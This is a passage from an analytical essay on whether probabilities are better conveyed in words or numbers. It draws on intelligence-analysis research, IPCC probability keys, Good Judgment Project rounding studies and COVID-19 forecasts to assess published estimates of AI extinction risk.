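This summary simplifies the case. The 30% figure doesn't appear in the memorandum. Friedman and colleagues take it from a 1979 book by Peter Wyden, published 18 years after the event. The memorandum gave Kennedy other grounds for optimism. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that the air operations and the airborne assault should succeed, and they assessed the chance of initial military success favourably. But they said ultimate success would depend on a large popular uprising or substantial follow-on forces, and warned that their information about the exiles' fighting quality was second- or third-hand. According to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume X*, they were judging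 a landing near the town of Trinidad, whereas the exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs.

A figure of 30% would have corrected Kennedy's reading of "fair", but he could not have learned from it that the estimate assumed an uprising, or that it might no longer apply once the landing site changed. Nobody knows whether he would have cancelled the invasion. The story is good evidence that a vague phrase can hide a serious doubt, but much weaker evidence that a number would have prevented the disaster.

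### Twenty-three NATO officers

Two memorable failures might be exceptions, so it helps to have people read the same phrases under the same conditions. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described such a test in *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, a chapter of his 1999 book on intelligence analysis. Twenty-three NATO military officers, all used to reading intelligence reports, saw a set of sentences that differed only in the expression of probability, such as "highly unlikely". For each one they gave the percentage they would understand if they met it in a report. They broadly agreed about "better than even" but varied widely on the other phrases. (People sometimes credit the test to Heuer himself, but he took it from a 1977 handbook by Scott Barclay and colleagues.)

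Wark's survey, published alongside Kent's essay as *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, had a similar result. Respondents generally agreed on the meaning of "probable" and a few equivalents but disagreed considerably about other expressions.

Heuer also described two analysts who had worked on an article stating that a cease-fire was holding "but could be broken within a week". They believed they agreed, but one had meant a chance of about 30% and the other about 80%.

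Vague words can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Heuer spent months arguing with a colleague about an important source. Heuer thought the source was probably genuine, and the colleague thought the source was probably under hostile control. When Heuer asked for a number, the colleague said at least 51%. Heuer's figure for the opposite view was also at least 51%. They realized that they were both very unsure, and stopped arguing.

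These cases support the claim that words are ambiguous. But 23 officers are too few to show how much readers in general disagree, and the test can't show that numbers are less ambiguous, because no group read numbers instead.

### Official keys to the words

Many organizations have kept the words and published a key giving the probabilities they stand for. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, uses "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Intelligence agencies introduced their own rules after the failures that led to the 2003 war in Iraq, and *Words or numbers?* (Dhami and Mandel, 2020) reports that virtually all of them also chose a key.

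Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, tested whether readers follow a key that gives the numerical meaning of such words. Participants read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and estimated the probability each one conveyed. Some participants had no key, some could consult one at any time, and some saw the numbers inside the sentence, as in "very likely" followed by "90% chance or greater". Even participants who had the key gave answers that differed significantly from the official meanings. Answers were closer to those meanings when the numbers appeared in the sentence.

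The result also holds outside the United States. Budescu, Por and colleagues, in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, repeated the work with 25 samples in 24 countries and 17 languages. Readers generally took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most put "very likely" at around 70%, according to a summary by Fordham University. Adding numbers beside the words doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme phrases, but that share was small to begin with.

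Translation adds to the problem. *Lost in translation?* compared how British and Chinese readers interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases. The British readings differed somewhat from the official meanings, and the Chinese readings differed much more and varied more from person to person.

Putting the numbers inside the text also worked for the key that US intelligence agencies use to define words such as "likely". *Verbal Probabilities* (2019) tested four ways of presenting that key on 924 people, and this one did best. Budescu (2016) went further, advising the IPCC to let its authors give a narrower range where the data justify one, for example "likely (65%–75%)".

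Writers, like readers, neglect keys. In January 2017, US intelligence agencies published their assessment of Russian interference in the previous year's presidential election, with a key to 14 expressions of probability. As Friedman and colleagues point out, none of the 14 appeared in the report's main judgments. Those judgments were stated with "high confidence" or "moderate confidence", terms that are meant to describe the quality of the evidence but that readers can easily mistake for statements of probability.

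### Words, numbers or both

The IPCC experiments compared words with words plus numbers, so they could not show whether the words helped. A later experiment added a group that saw only numbers. Its participants, 902 adults in the United States and Canada, saw NATO's key, in which "unlikely" means 10% to 40% and "likely" means 60% to 90%. They then read a senior analyst's forecast about whether half of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or die, in another version), and gave their best estimate of the probability the analyst had in mind.

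| Form of the forecast | Best estimate inside the official range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

The median reader of the words alone put both "likely" and "unlikely" at close to 50%. Many of those readers may have meant "I don't know". The forecast also contained the word "half", which could have suggested 50% to anyone looking for a number. But words still did worse after the researchers removed everyone who had answered about 50%, and even among people who had chosen to look at the key again just before answering.

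This is the best evidence for the third step of the argument, but it also shows that numbers only partly prevent misreading. About three in ten people who saw the range gave a best estimate outside it, even though it was on their screen. Readers also gave the lowest and highest probabilities they thought the analyst might have had in mind. These were about 32 percentage points apart on average, and seeing numbers did not significantly narrow the gap.

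Using words alongside a numerical range did no harm in this experiment, but it can in other cases. People who read that a side effect of a cancer treatment was "common", affecting up to 1 patient in 10, overestimated the risk by much more than people who read only "up to 1 in 10", though both groups overestimated it.

### What "negligible" and "a real risk" could mean

None of these experiments was about AI, and most of the phrases they tested describe larger probabilities than those in dispute over AI risk. Kent's lowest phrase, "almost certainly not", covers roughly 2% to 12%, so it would fit both the AI experts' median in the XPT (3%) and their upper quartile (12%). The superforecasters' median of 0.38% falls below that range, where Kent's only term was "impossibility". If readers find it hard to tell "likely" from "unlikely", they will hardly be able to work out which of these estimates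 a speaker means.

Kent also noticed that although a 30% chance of something important deserves attention, an analyst who follows the chart and calls it "improbable" will probably sound more dismissive than intended. Heuer gave the example of an ambassador who reads that there is "little chance" of a terrorist attack on the embassy. An ambassador who already thinks the chance is 1 in 100 may do very little, while one who thinks it is 1 in 4 may do a lot, and both will think the report confirms their view. A minister who reads that there is "little chance" of an AI catastrophe can likewise take it to confirm an existing view.

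Some words people use about AI mix the size of the risk with what to do about it. "Negligible" means small enough to ignore, and how small that is depends on the harm. Most people would ignore a 1 in 1,000 chance of rain but would not board a plane with a 1 in 1,000 chance of crashing. Someone who calls the risk of human extinction from AI negligible might mean 1 in a million, or might mean 1 in 200 and think governments have more pressing problems.

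"Not urgent or serious" can reflect timing as well as probability. A person could put the risk at 5% by 2100, expect nearly all of it to come after 2070, and call it "not urgent" without thinking it small. Another person could use the same phrase because they think the idea is science fiction. "A real risk" might mean only that the danger is not imaginary, which is compatible with a probability of 0.1%, or that it is large enough to justify slowing AI development, for which some people would require a probability of 20%.

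Collins and Mandel (2019), in *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers*, found experimentally that words convey an implied recommendation more clearly than they convey a probability, and that numbers do the reverse. This helps explain why campaigners on either side may prefer words. It is also a good reason to use numbers in a policy debate, where two people might agree that a risk is 2% but disagree about whether it justifies a new law. If they used only words, they could easily mistake that disagreement for one about the facts.

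A number only helps if the event and the date are as clear as it is. People who assume different events or dates for "10%" will misunderstand each other as badly as Kent's board did.

### How people misread numbers

Speakers can use numbers as loosely as words. In 2023, Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put her p(doom) at about 15%. Taken literally, that is nearly the risk of dying in one round of Russian roulette. Listeners can't tell whether she meant the figure literally and felt optimistic compared with people who say 50%, or just chose a number that sounded low. They still learned more than they would have from "optimist" alone, because few people would have taken that word to mean a 15% risk.

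People have the most trouble with small probabilities. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey, there was a millionfold gap between the public's answers in odds and in percentages, far larger than any confusion over "likely". The gap shows that people can struggle to express very small probabilities as well as to understand them, so a person who says "1%" may have no settled belief of that size. The argument for using numbers is therefore stronger when the dispute is between 5% and 40% than when it is between 0.01% and 1%.

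People also make mistakes when they calculate with probabilities, although those who are good with numbers do better in experiments. In a chapter about errors in estimating probabilities, Heuer wrote that an attack with a 5% chance in any one month has a 60% chance over a year, which he got by adding up the 12 months. If each month brings an independent 5% risk, the correct figure is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46%.

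Dhami and Mandel accept that numbers are harder to get from analysts and that less numerate readers may misunderstand them. They still favour numbers because training and practice can reduce these problems, whereas the problems with words are inherent. This argument is persuasive for an intelligence agency, which can train its analysts and many of its readers. It is less persuasive for AI risk, because most people see the estimates in headlines.

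People also repeat numbers without their caveats. Kent's office once had to produce tables of how a foreign power might divide a future stockpile of nuclear material among weapons that did not yet exist. The analysts feared that the tables would circulate without the warnings, so they printed across them in red that nobody should use them without the cautionary text. AI catastrophe estimates carry no such notice, which adds to the critics' worry that a percentage makes a guess look well founded.

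People often prefer to receive probabilities as numbers but to express their own in words, which take less effort and are harder to prove wrong afterwards. Of the US National Weather Service tweets that expressed a probability, 99.9% did so in words, although its forecasters have plenty of numbers. The experiments suggest that the public understands numbers better than words, although some experts believe the public can't handle numbers.

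Giving numbers doesn't reliably make forecasters more credible, though earlier research had suggested it would. Collins and Mandel found that numbers added credibility only when a forecaster had called an event improbable and it then happened. When the improbable event did not happen, people found forecasters who had used words more credible. For forecasts of probable events, the choice between words and numbers made no difference to credibility.

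None of this research measures whether the belief behind a number is accurate. Officials can be overconfident whether they use words or numbers, and *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025) studies this problem in nearly 2,000 of them. Rounding skilled forecasters' numbers to a few verbal categories does make them less accurate, but only because the forecasters had useful information to begin with. If the 1951 estimate had said 65%, as Kent meant, instead of "a serious possibility", the State Department would have understood him and thought an invasion more likely than not. The fact that no invasion happened does not show that 65% was unreasonable, but stating the number clearly would not have made it more accurate.

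## How much information a rough number carries

Critics of AI catastrophe estimates often complain of false precision. A figure such as 3% looks like a measurement, although the person who gave it may not know whether 1% or 10% would be better. Friedman and colleagues quote Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a leading textbook on intelligence work, making the same complaint about forecasts in general. He asked what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction", and thought an analyst who gives either is relying on gut feeling. Defenders reply that gut feelings can contain information, and that replacing the number with a vague word loses some of it.

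### Precision, accuracy and information

The precision of an estimate is how finely it distinguishes between values, so 3.2% is more precise than "between 1% and 10%". Its accuracy is how close it comes to the truth, which for probabilities usually means how well the forecaster scores over many questions. An estimate is informative if learning it helps people predict or decide better.

A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high is precise but inaccurate, and it can still show whether someone has gained weight. A broken scale stuck at 70.0 kg is useless even to a person who weighs 70 kg, although its reading is accurate for them.

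An estimate can therefore be too precise, as critics complain, and still be informative. Someone who says 3% but could not distinguish that risk from one of 1% or 10% has been too precise. The figure is still informative if the same person would have said 0.01% about a risk that really was that small. Experiments can test whether people make such distinctions, and the best evidence comes from forecasts of world affairs.

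### Rounding 888,328 forecasts

Friedman and colleagues used Good Judgment Project records of 888,328 forecasts that 1,832 people made between 2011 and 2015 on 380 yes-or-no questions. All the forecasts were percentages. The researchers replaced each percentage with the midpoint of a broader category, recalculated the Brier scores and measured how much worse they became. If the finer differences had been arbitrary, rounding would not have worsened the scores, and it might even have improved them by pulling overconfident forecasts back from the extremes.

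The categories were based on how intelligence analysts express uncertainty. "We assess that", on its own, implies only that something is more likely than not, which gives two categories. Low, moderate and high confidence give three. Scales of words such as "very unlikely" and "likely" usually have seven. The researchers tried both seven equal categories and the official 2015 US scale, whose categories are narrower at the two ends and around 50%.

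Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to a coup that does not happen. The squared gap between forecast and outcome is 0.0004. Rounding to the midpoint of one of seven equal categories turns the 2% into about 7% and raises the squared gap to 0.005. With three categories the forecast becomes 17% and the squared gap 0.028, and with two they become 25% and 0.063. If the coup does happen, rounding improves the score. Rounding therefore makes forecasters' scores worse overall only if the events they give low numbers to rarely happen.

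The table gives the average percentage increase in the Brier score across questions, followed by the median increase.

| Rounded to | All forecasters | Untrained, working alone | Trained, working in groups | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official seven terms | 0.7% / 0.9% | 0.5% / 0.6% | 0.8% / 0.9% | 6.1% / 1.7% |
| Seven equal categories | 1.9% / 1.2% | 0.5% / 0.2% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 40.4% / 10.2% |
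| Three categories | 11.8% / 7.3% | 5.9% / 3.6% | 17.8% / 11.0% | 236.1% / 54.7% |
| Two categories | 31.4% / 22.1% | 15.0% / 9.9% | 48.6% / 30.1% | 562.0% / 141.7% |

Sorting forecasts into coarser categories reduced superforecasters' accuracy the most because their forecasts contained the most information. Their average percentage losses exaggerate the effect, since their error scores on many questions were already close to zero and even a small absolute increase was a huge percentage. The median losses are a better guide, and even by that measure, reducing their forecasts to two categories more than doubled their error.

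Most people's forecasts lost almost no accuracy when expressed on the official seven-term scale. An agency that made its typical analysts switch from those seven terms to percentages could expect their forecasts to become less than 1% more accurate. The stronger reason to switch is that readers misunderstand the terms.

The researchers also measured how many categories forecasts could be divided into before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. The number averaged about six per question, but it exceeded seven for 42% of the questions. The average superforecaster could use about 11 categories, roughly the number produced by rounding to the nearest 10%. Scott Alexander goes further than this result in holding that even the last digit of a very good forecaster's number adds information, though the researchers' cautious test may have missed small gains.

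People who had an hour's training in probability, worked in teams or answered more questions were able to use more categories. Some of the apparent benefit of answering more questions is statistical, because small losses are easier to detect in a longer record. Education, skill with numbers and style of thinking made almost no difference once the researchers had allowed for forecasting skill. Kent's "poets" may therefore need practice more than mathematical talent.

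The study has limits that matter for AI. People made their forecasts an average of 76 days before the question closed, so the results don't cover horizons of years or decades. The losses did persist after the researchers excluded the easiest cases, near-certain forecasts from a question's last two weeks. The researchers also didn't randomly assign forecasters to use words or numbers. They simulated verbal forecasts by rounding numerical ones, and people who actually think in words might behave differently.

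AI catastrophe estimates mostly lie near the bottom of the probability scale, where the results were more mixed. In *When It Comes to Forecasting, Put a Number On It*, a post by the Early Warning Project, which estimates the risk of mass atrocities, Friedman said that forecasters gained most from precision when they described very small probabilities, and that they could reliably tell a 2% chance from a 5% chance. This holds for superforecasters. Rounding their forecasts below about 14% or above about 86% to seven equal categories made the scores 32% worse at the median, compared with 1% for forecasts near 50%. But when the researchers rounded everyone's extreme forecasts, the median score improved slightly, and by 7.5% under the logarithmic score, because the typical participant's very low and very high numbers were too extreme.

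Nearly a fifth of the forecasts were exactly 0% or 100%, so participants often did not try to distinguish between tiny probabilities. And 380 questions are too few to show whether anyone can tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

### Do numbers create an illusion of rigour?

Even an informative number could do harm if officials trusted it too much. A 2007 US intelligence estimate on Iraq avoided percentages on the grounds that they "would imply more rigor than we intend". *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this fear on 407 national security officials, most of them US officers at or near the rank of colonel, and on 3,017 people recruited online.

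In one experiment, participants read fictional plans, such as a raid to free three aid workers held by the Islamic State in Syria. Some read that the hostages were "likely" to be at the site, and others read that there was a 65% chance. They then rated, on separate seven-point scales, their support for the raid and for waiting for more information.

The researchers found that people who read numbers were less willing to act and more inclined to wait, the opposite of what we would expect if numbers created an illusion of rigour. Among 199 officials who read only about the hostages, average support for the raid was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and support for waiting was 3.14 with words and 4.11 with numbers. Numbers also made the online participants more cautious. The effect was less consistent among the other 208 officials, who read about three different plans, and numbers lowered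 their support by only 0.10 points overall, which could easily be chance.

The numbers may also have made the raid sound worse than the words did. A review that the researchers cite found that people usually take "likely" to mean 69%, "very likely" 85% and "unlikely" 16%. In the hostage plan, the corresponding numbers were 65% for finding the hostages, 80% for getting them out alive and 35% for harming civilians. People who saw the numbers might therefore have been more cautious because they had better information about the analysts' views, not because seeing percentages generally makes people more cautious.

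The experiment is still good evidence against the claim that numbers reliably push officials into rash action. It is weaker evidence about public debate over AI, because every participant read a warning that the analysts' judgments were subjective and based on incomplete information, and headlines about p(doom) seldom include such a warning. It is also unclear what extra caution would mean for AI policy, since a cautious official might delay either a restrictive law or the approval of a powerful new model.

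The researchers found more support for a different worry, that giving numbers makes people overconfident. They asked 208 officials and 1,561 online participants 35 questions, mostly about facts such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. The officials who used percentages had Brier scores 14% worse than those who used words, and the gap among online participants was 11%. Scoring the words by their usual meanings narrowed these gaps to 6% and 4%. People who used percentages gave more extreme answers. The officials' percentages were on average 26 points from 50%, compared with 19 for words.

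The weakest participants accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. Among those who scored better than the median, words and numbers did about equally well. This fits the rounding study, in which coarser categories made superforecasters much less accurate but slightly improved the typical participant's most extreme forecasts.

Later evidence gives less reason to blame overconfidence on the use of numbers. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* covers 63,130 judgments by 1,894 officials from more than 40 countries. When the officials gave a statement a 90% chance of being true, it was true only 58% of the time, and 96% of them would have scored better if they had been less certain about everything. They showed similar biases in words and in numbers, and two minutes of training reduced their overconfidence. An untrained official who puts a percentage on AI risk may well be overconfident,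 but would probably be overconfident in words too.

This could make an estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI too low or too high. Overconfident people usually give unlikely events too low a probability, but these officials also judged too many statements to be true, which would make their estimates too high.

### Adding a rough estimate to an existing belief

A simple calculation shows how much information an unreliable estimate can carry. Suppose a minister must estimate the probability that a careful person with all the available evidence would assign to some AI catastrophe. The minister's middle guess is 1 in 10,000, but it could easily be wrong by a factor of 30 in either direction. A forecaster then says 1%. The minister knows that this forecaster comes within a factor of ten of the right figure only about two times in three.

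For errors of this size it is easiest to work on a logarithmic scale, where each step is a factor of ten. On this scale 1 in 10,000 is −4 and 1% is −2. The minister's prior belief (the one held before hearing the forecaster) has a spread of 1.5, and the forecaster's noise is 1.0, both as standard deviations. If both follow the usual bell curve, the forecaster's estimate should get a weight of

1.5² / (1.5² + 1.0²) = 2.25 / 3.25 ≈ 69%,

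and the prior gets the other 31%. The minister's new middle guess is 0.69 × (−2) + 0.31 × (−4) ≈ −2.6, or about 0.24%. This is 24 times the old guess, although the minister knew that the forecaster was often wrong by a factor of ten. The spread also shrinks, from 1.5 to 0.83.

A decision should depend on the average of the possible values, not just the middle guess, and a small chance of a high value pulls that average up. The minister's average was about 1% before hearing the forecaster and is about 1.4% afterwards, so this estimate would hardly change a decision. But if the forecaster had said 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, the average would have dropped to about 0.013%. The forecaster is informative because different answers would have left the minister with very different beliefs.

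The weight depends heavily on the noise. If the noise were 3.0 instead of 1.0, the forecaster would often be wrong by a factor of 1,000, and the weight would be only 20%. Narayanan and Kapoor claim that the judgments behind AI extinction estimates contain too little evidence, which amounts to saying that the noise is very large. Nobody can measure the noise directly, because that would require knowing the right answer.

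Disagreement among experts gives a minimum for the typical size of their errors. If the AI experts' answers in the XPT, with quartiles of 0.25% and 12%, follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, their standard deviation is about 1.25 orders of magnitude. A minister with the same prior should therefore give a single expert's estimate a weight of at most about 59%. The right weight could be much lower, because disagreement reflects only the errors that experts do not share.

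### When the spread between estimates matters

A rough estimate can also be good enough when a decision depends only on whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and would prevent $1 trillion of harm if a catastrophe were otherwise going to happen. It is worth the money if the chance of that catastrophe is above 0.1%, the cost divided by the harm prevented. If it would prevent only $100 billion of harm, the threshold is 1%. Many people object to putting a price on human extinction, but any policy that weighs costs against risks has such a threshold, even if nobody states it.

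The XPT medians for AI extinction were 0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for AI experts. The difference affects the decision about a measure only if the risk threshold for adopting it lies between those figures. At a threshold of 1%, for example, the experts' figure supports the measure and the superforecasters' does not. At 0.1% both figures support it, and at 5% both count against it.

The same pair of numbers can therefore settle an argument about a cheap measure, such as requiring companies to report accidents, but not one about an expensive measure, such as halting frontier development. Comparing the numbers with a threshold also shows where more research would be most useful. Narrowing the gap between 0.38% and 3% would be very useful to someone whose threshold is 1%, but of no use to someone whose threshold is 0.1%.

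However, the example makes the estimates look more useful than they are, because medians don't show the disagreement within each group. At least a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures close to zero, which would count against the measure even with a threshold of 0.1%. Agreement on one side of a threshold also doesn't help unless the true risk is on that side, and both groups could be wrong in the same direction.

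### Errors that forecasters share

Defenders often answer worries about noise by pointing out that averaging removes it, which works well when errors are independent. On the XPT questions that have resolved, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the median forecast was more accurate than individual participants' forecasts by about one standard deviation. The median probably did slightly better than a forecast of no change, but it did not beat simply extending past trends.

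Averaging does nothing about errors that forecasters have in common. Suppose that each person's error on the logarithmic scale has two parts, one that everyone shares and one that is personal. If the variance of the total error is σ² and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, the shared part has a variance of ρσ² and the personal part has a variance of (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging over *n* people divides only the personal part by *n*:

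Variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ² / *n*

The table shows the typical error of the average when each individual's typical error is a factor of ten (σ = 1).

| Correlation | 1 person | 10 people | 100 people | Unlimited people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | factor of 10 | factor of 2.1 | factor of 1.3 | none |
| 0.3 | factor of 10 | factor of 4.1 | factor of 3.6 | factor of 3.5 |
| 0.5 | factor of 10 | factor of 5.5 | factor of 5.1 | factor of 5.1 |

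If forecasters' errors have a correlation of 0.3, the average of a hundred forecasts is about as accurate as the average of three independent ones, and adding another thousand forecasters would barely improve it. If all the forecasters rely on a mistaken premise that makes the risk look ten times too high or too low, their average will be wrong by the same factor.

The XPT results suggest shared errors. If participants had made only independent errors of about this size, the medians of two groups with dozens of members each would rarely have differed by a factor of eight. Some shared influence must therefore have pulled members of at least one group away from the best estimate, though the disagreement does not show which group. The Forecasting Research Institute also found that people who gave higher estimates for AI risk tended to give higher ones for biological and nuclear risks. They may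 have had good reasons, such as a belief that modern societies are fragile, but a general tendency to pessimism or optimism would produce the same pattern. If most of a group's members share that tendency, it will shift the group's median too.

Participants had also seen many of the same numbers. FRI's background material on AI extinction listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, suspected that others had treated Toby Ord's estimate of 10% as the pessimistic extreme and had been unwilling to go above it. If so, their answers partly repeated earlier estimates and should count for less than the same number of independent judgments.

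### How a change of format moved the public's estimates

The wording of a question can also push everyone who answers it in the same direction. FRI's report on the XPT includes a survey of 912 college graduates, who gave a median of 2% for human extinction caused by AI by 2100 and 5% for extinction from any cause. In a follow-up, FRI asked people from the same sample to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance", after showing them example probabilities such as a coin landing tails (1 in 2), death by lightning (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). The median was now 1 in 30 million for AI extinction and 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause.

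| Cause of extinction by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as odds | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |

FRI changed the format and the examples at the same time, so the results cannot show how much each contributed. The examples probably suggested that very small numbers were normal answers, just as a percentage scale suggests numbers between 1 and 99. The format may also have had an effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally perceive a risk as greater when they read it as "1 in 20" than when they read it as "5%". Someone who wants to say "very unlikely" may therefore choose a smaller probability when answering in odds.

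Surveying more people would not have revealed this problem. With ten thousand answers in each format, the medians could have been very stable, at about 2% for percentages and about 1 in 30 million for odds. The public's figures may still show which dangers people worry about most, but their absolute size means very little.

Superforecasters and AI experts are probably less suggestible, but a much smaller effect could still matter for their estimates. On a logarithmic scale, the public's median estimate of AI extinction risk moved more than six times the distance between the superforecasters' median and the experts'. If an effect one-sixth as strong influenced only one of these two groups, it could account for almost all of their disagreement.

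The lower of the public's two answers, 1 in 30 million, is not more credible because it sounds less alarmist. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that any argument for a tiny risk might contain a mistake, and that the chance of a mistake can be far greater than the risk itself. Their test case was the safety calculations for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator. Suppose someone argues that the chance of AI extinction is 1 in 30 million, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is actually 1%. The overall risk is then about 1 in 100,000, 300 times higher, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error. Few people could honestly claim to be certain enough about the future of AI to defend 1 in 30 million. This does not make the public's other answer, 2%, correct, since the format of the question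 may have influenced it just as much.

Asking the same people in more than one format is a sensible precaution, because it shows whether their answers agree. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* recommends giving readers a risk in several forms and not comparing "1 in X" figures that have different denominators. It also suggests that frequencies may work better than percentages below 1%. As frequencies, the XPT medians are 38 in 10,000 for superforecasters and 300 in 10,000 for AI experts, which makes the gap easy to see without a decimal point.

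## Forecasts of the COVID-19 pandemic

Defenders of AI catastrophe estimates argue that skilled forecasters predicted the COVID-19 pandemic well, even though nobody in January 2020 had a record of forecasting it. Nobody has a record of forecasting AI catastrophes either. If the forecasters did predict the pandemic well, skill acquired on elections and treaties can extend to new kinds of events, and critics cannot dismiss a forecast about AI just because AI is new. The argument requires that the forecasts were good and that COVID-19 was new in the way an AI catastrophe would be.

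### What would count as skill on a new event

A forecast of a new kind of event is evidence of skill only if it beats a simple mechanical rule, such as assuming that cases will keep rising at last week's rate. It must also be made early, because the next day's total is easy to forecast, and it must answer a question that was asked before the answer was obvious. Forecasters who are asked how many cases there will be can tell from the question that there is an outbreak worth asking about, so a good answer doesn't show that they could have foreseen the outbreak.

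### How many cases by 20 March 2020?

The most famous test is Good Judgment Open's *How many total cases of Wuhan coronavirus (2019-nCoV) will have been reported* (2020), a question that opened on 28 January on a public forecasting site. The company behind the site, Good Judgment, grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Forecasters had to predict how many cases the World Health Organization (WHO) would have reported by 20 March. The count was 2,798 the day before the question opened. Forecasters divided their probability among five ranges: fewer than 10,000, 10,000 to 25,000, 25,000 to 100,000, 100,000 to 200,000, and more than 200,000.

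The company's professional superforecasters also worked on the question. *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), a post on Scott Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, notes that on 20 February they gave only a 3% chance to more than 200,000 cases. According to *Superforecaster Fridays* (2020), a weekly bulletin from the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group, their probability for 100,000 to 200,000 cases peaked at 96% in early March. By 13 March it had fallen to 86%, and they gave 13% to more than 200,000. The total passed 200,000 on 19 March, and WHO reported 234,073 cases the next day.

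In the *Time* article *'Superforecasters' Are Making Eerily Accurate Predictions About COVID-19*, Law (2020) listed this forecast among the team's successes. Law wrote that in early February the team had predicted between 100,000 and 200,000 cases worldwide by 20 March, and that the total reached 200,000 on 19 March. Good Judgment later quoted the "eerily accurate" verdict in *Superforecasting Post-COVID Reopening* (2022). But Cambridge's Winton Centre for Risk and Evidence Communication treated the 3% as a warning about overconfidence. It wrote in an announcement, *New blog*, that such a miss by the best forecasters "should humble us all".

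The table shows scores for the probabilities given to "more than 200,000". It also includes a chance forecast, which splits the probability equally among the ranges still possible (three on 20 February and two on 13 March).

| Date | Forecast | More than 200,000 | Squared gap | Log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 February | Superforecasters | 3% | 0.94 | −3.51 |
| 20 February | Chance | 33% | 0.44 | −1.10 |
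| Early March | Superforecasters | at most 4% | at least 0.92 | at best −3.22 |
| 13 March | Superforecasters | 13% | 0.76 | −2.04 |
| 13 March | Chance | 50% | 0.25 | −0.69 |

The superforecasters did worse than chance throughout. Law could reply that they missed narrowly, and ordinary Brier scoring does not measure how close a miss was. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021), in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting*, used a version that does. One such method scores the forecast at each of the four boundaries between ranges and averages the results. This reduces the superforecasters' error on 13 March from 0.76 to 0.19, but it also reduces the chance forecast's error from 0.25 to 0.06, so the superforecasters still do worse than chance.

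A reasonable forecast can still score badly on one question, so it helps to look at the data forecasters had. These are WHO's counts.

| Date | China | Other countries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 February | 46,550 | 447 | 46,997 |
| 3 March | 80,304 | 10,565 | 90,869 |
| 6 March | 80,711 | 17,481 | 98,192 |
| 13 March | 80,991 | 51,633 | 132,624 |

In mid-February the outbreak appeared almost entirely confined to China. WHO's *Coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19) Situation Report* (2020) for 13 February recorded six new cases in the rest of the world. If the total had kept rising by the same number each day, it would have reached about 113,000 by 20 March. It was sensible to consider 100,000 to 200,000 the most likely range, but 3% was a very low probability for the virus spreading widely elsewhere.

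The 96% in early March is harder to defend. The global total looked stable because China had almost stopped reporting new cases, but the count in other countries rose by 65% between WHO's reports of 3 and 6 March. Holding China's figure fixed and letting the rest grow at that pace would have given about 264,000 cases by 20 March. The same method was more accurate a week later. WHO's *Coronavirus disease (COVID-19) Update #16* (2020) shows that cases outside China had roughly tripled in seven days. Another week of such growth gives about 233,500 cases, within 600 of the actual figure. In its commentary that day, Eurasia Group assumed a steady daily increase and projected about 190,000, but warned that faster spread could easily push the total past 200,000.

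The rule that worked is easy to pick in hindsight. Starting from the global total on 6 March and adding the latest daily increase for two more weeks gives 138,000, which is inside the range that the superforecasters favoured. But a new infection typically spreads exponentially until people change their behaviour or run out of others to infect, and a forecaster with a talent for unfamiliar events should have given that possibility more than 4%.

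None of this shows that superforecasters are bad at forecasting epidemics, because events with a 3% chance sometimes happen and several forecasts on one question amount to a single test. The Winton Centre's general lesson about overconfidence was based on as little evidence as Law's praise.

The people who wrote the questions also underestimated the virus. On 21 February, Good Judgment Open opened *How many fatalities caused by the Wuhan coronavirus (COVID-19) will the World* (2020), about deaths by 1 June. The highest answer available was "more than 5,500", so a forecaster who expected hundreds of thousands of deaths could not say so. The death toll passed 5,500 by 15 March, eleven weeks before the question's end date.

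Two Metaculus questions suggest that forecasting became easier as data came in. On Metaculus' baseline score, a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the possible answers gets zero. The community scored −13.9 on *How many total confirmed cases of coronavirus outside of China will be* (2020), which opened on 7 February, and 99.0 on *How many total confirmed cases of novel coronavirus will be reported in* (2020), which opened on 4 March and covered part of the western Pacific. The questions differed in subject as well as date, so they only illustrate the pattern, but a study of disease experts found the same one.

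### What disease experts expected

McAndrew and Reich (2022), in *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, surveyed 41 experts who model infectious diseases. The 13 weekly surveys ran from 18 February to 11 May 2020, and about 19 experts took part in a typical week. McAndrew and Reich compared the experts with an "unskilled forecaster", which for most questions spread probability evenly between the lowest and highest values any expert had proposed.

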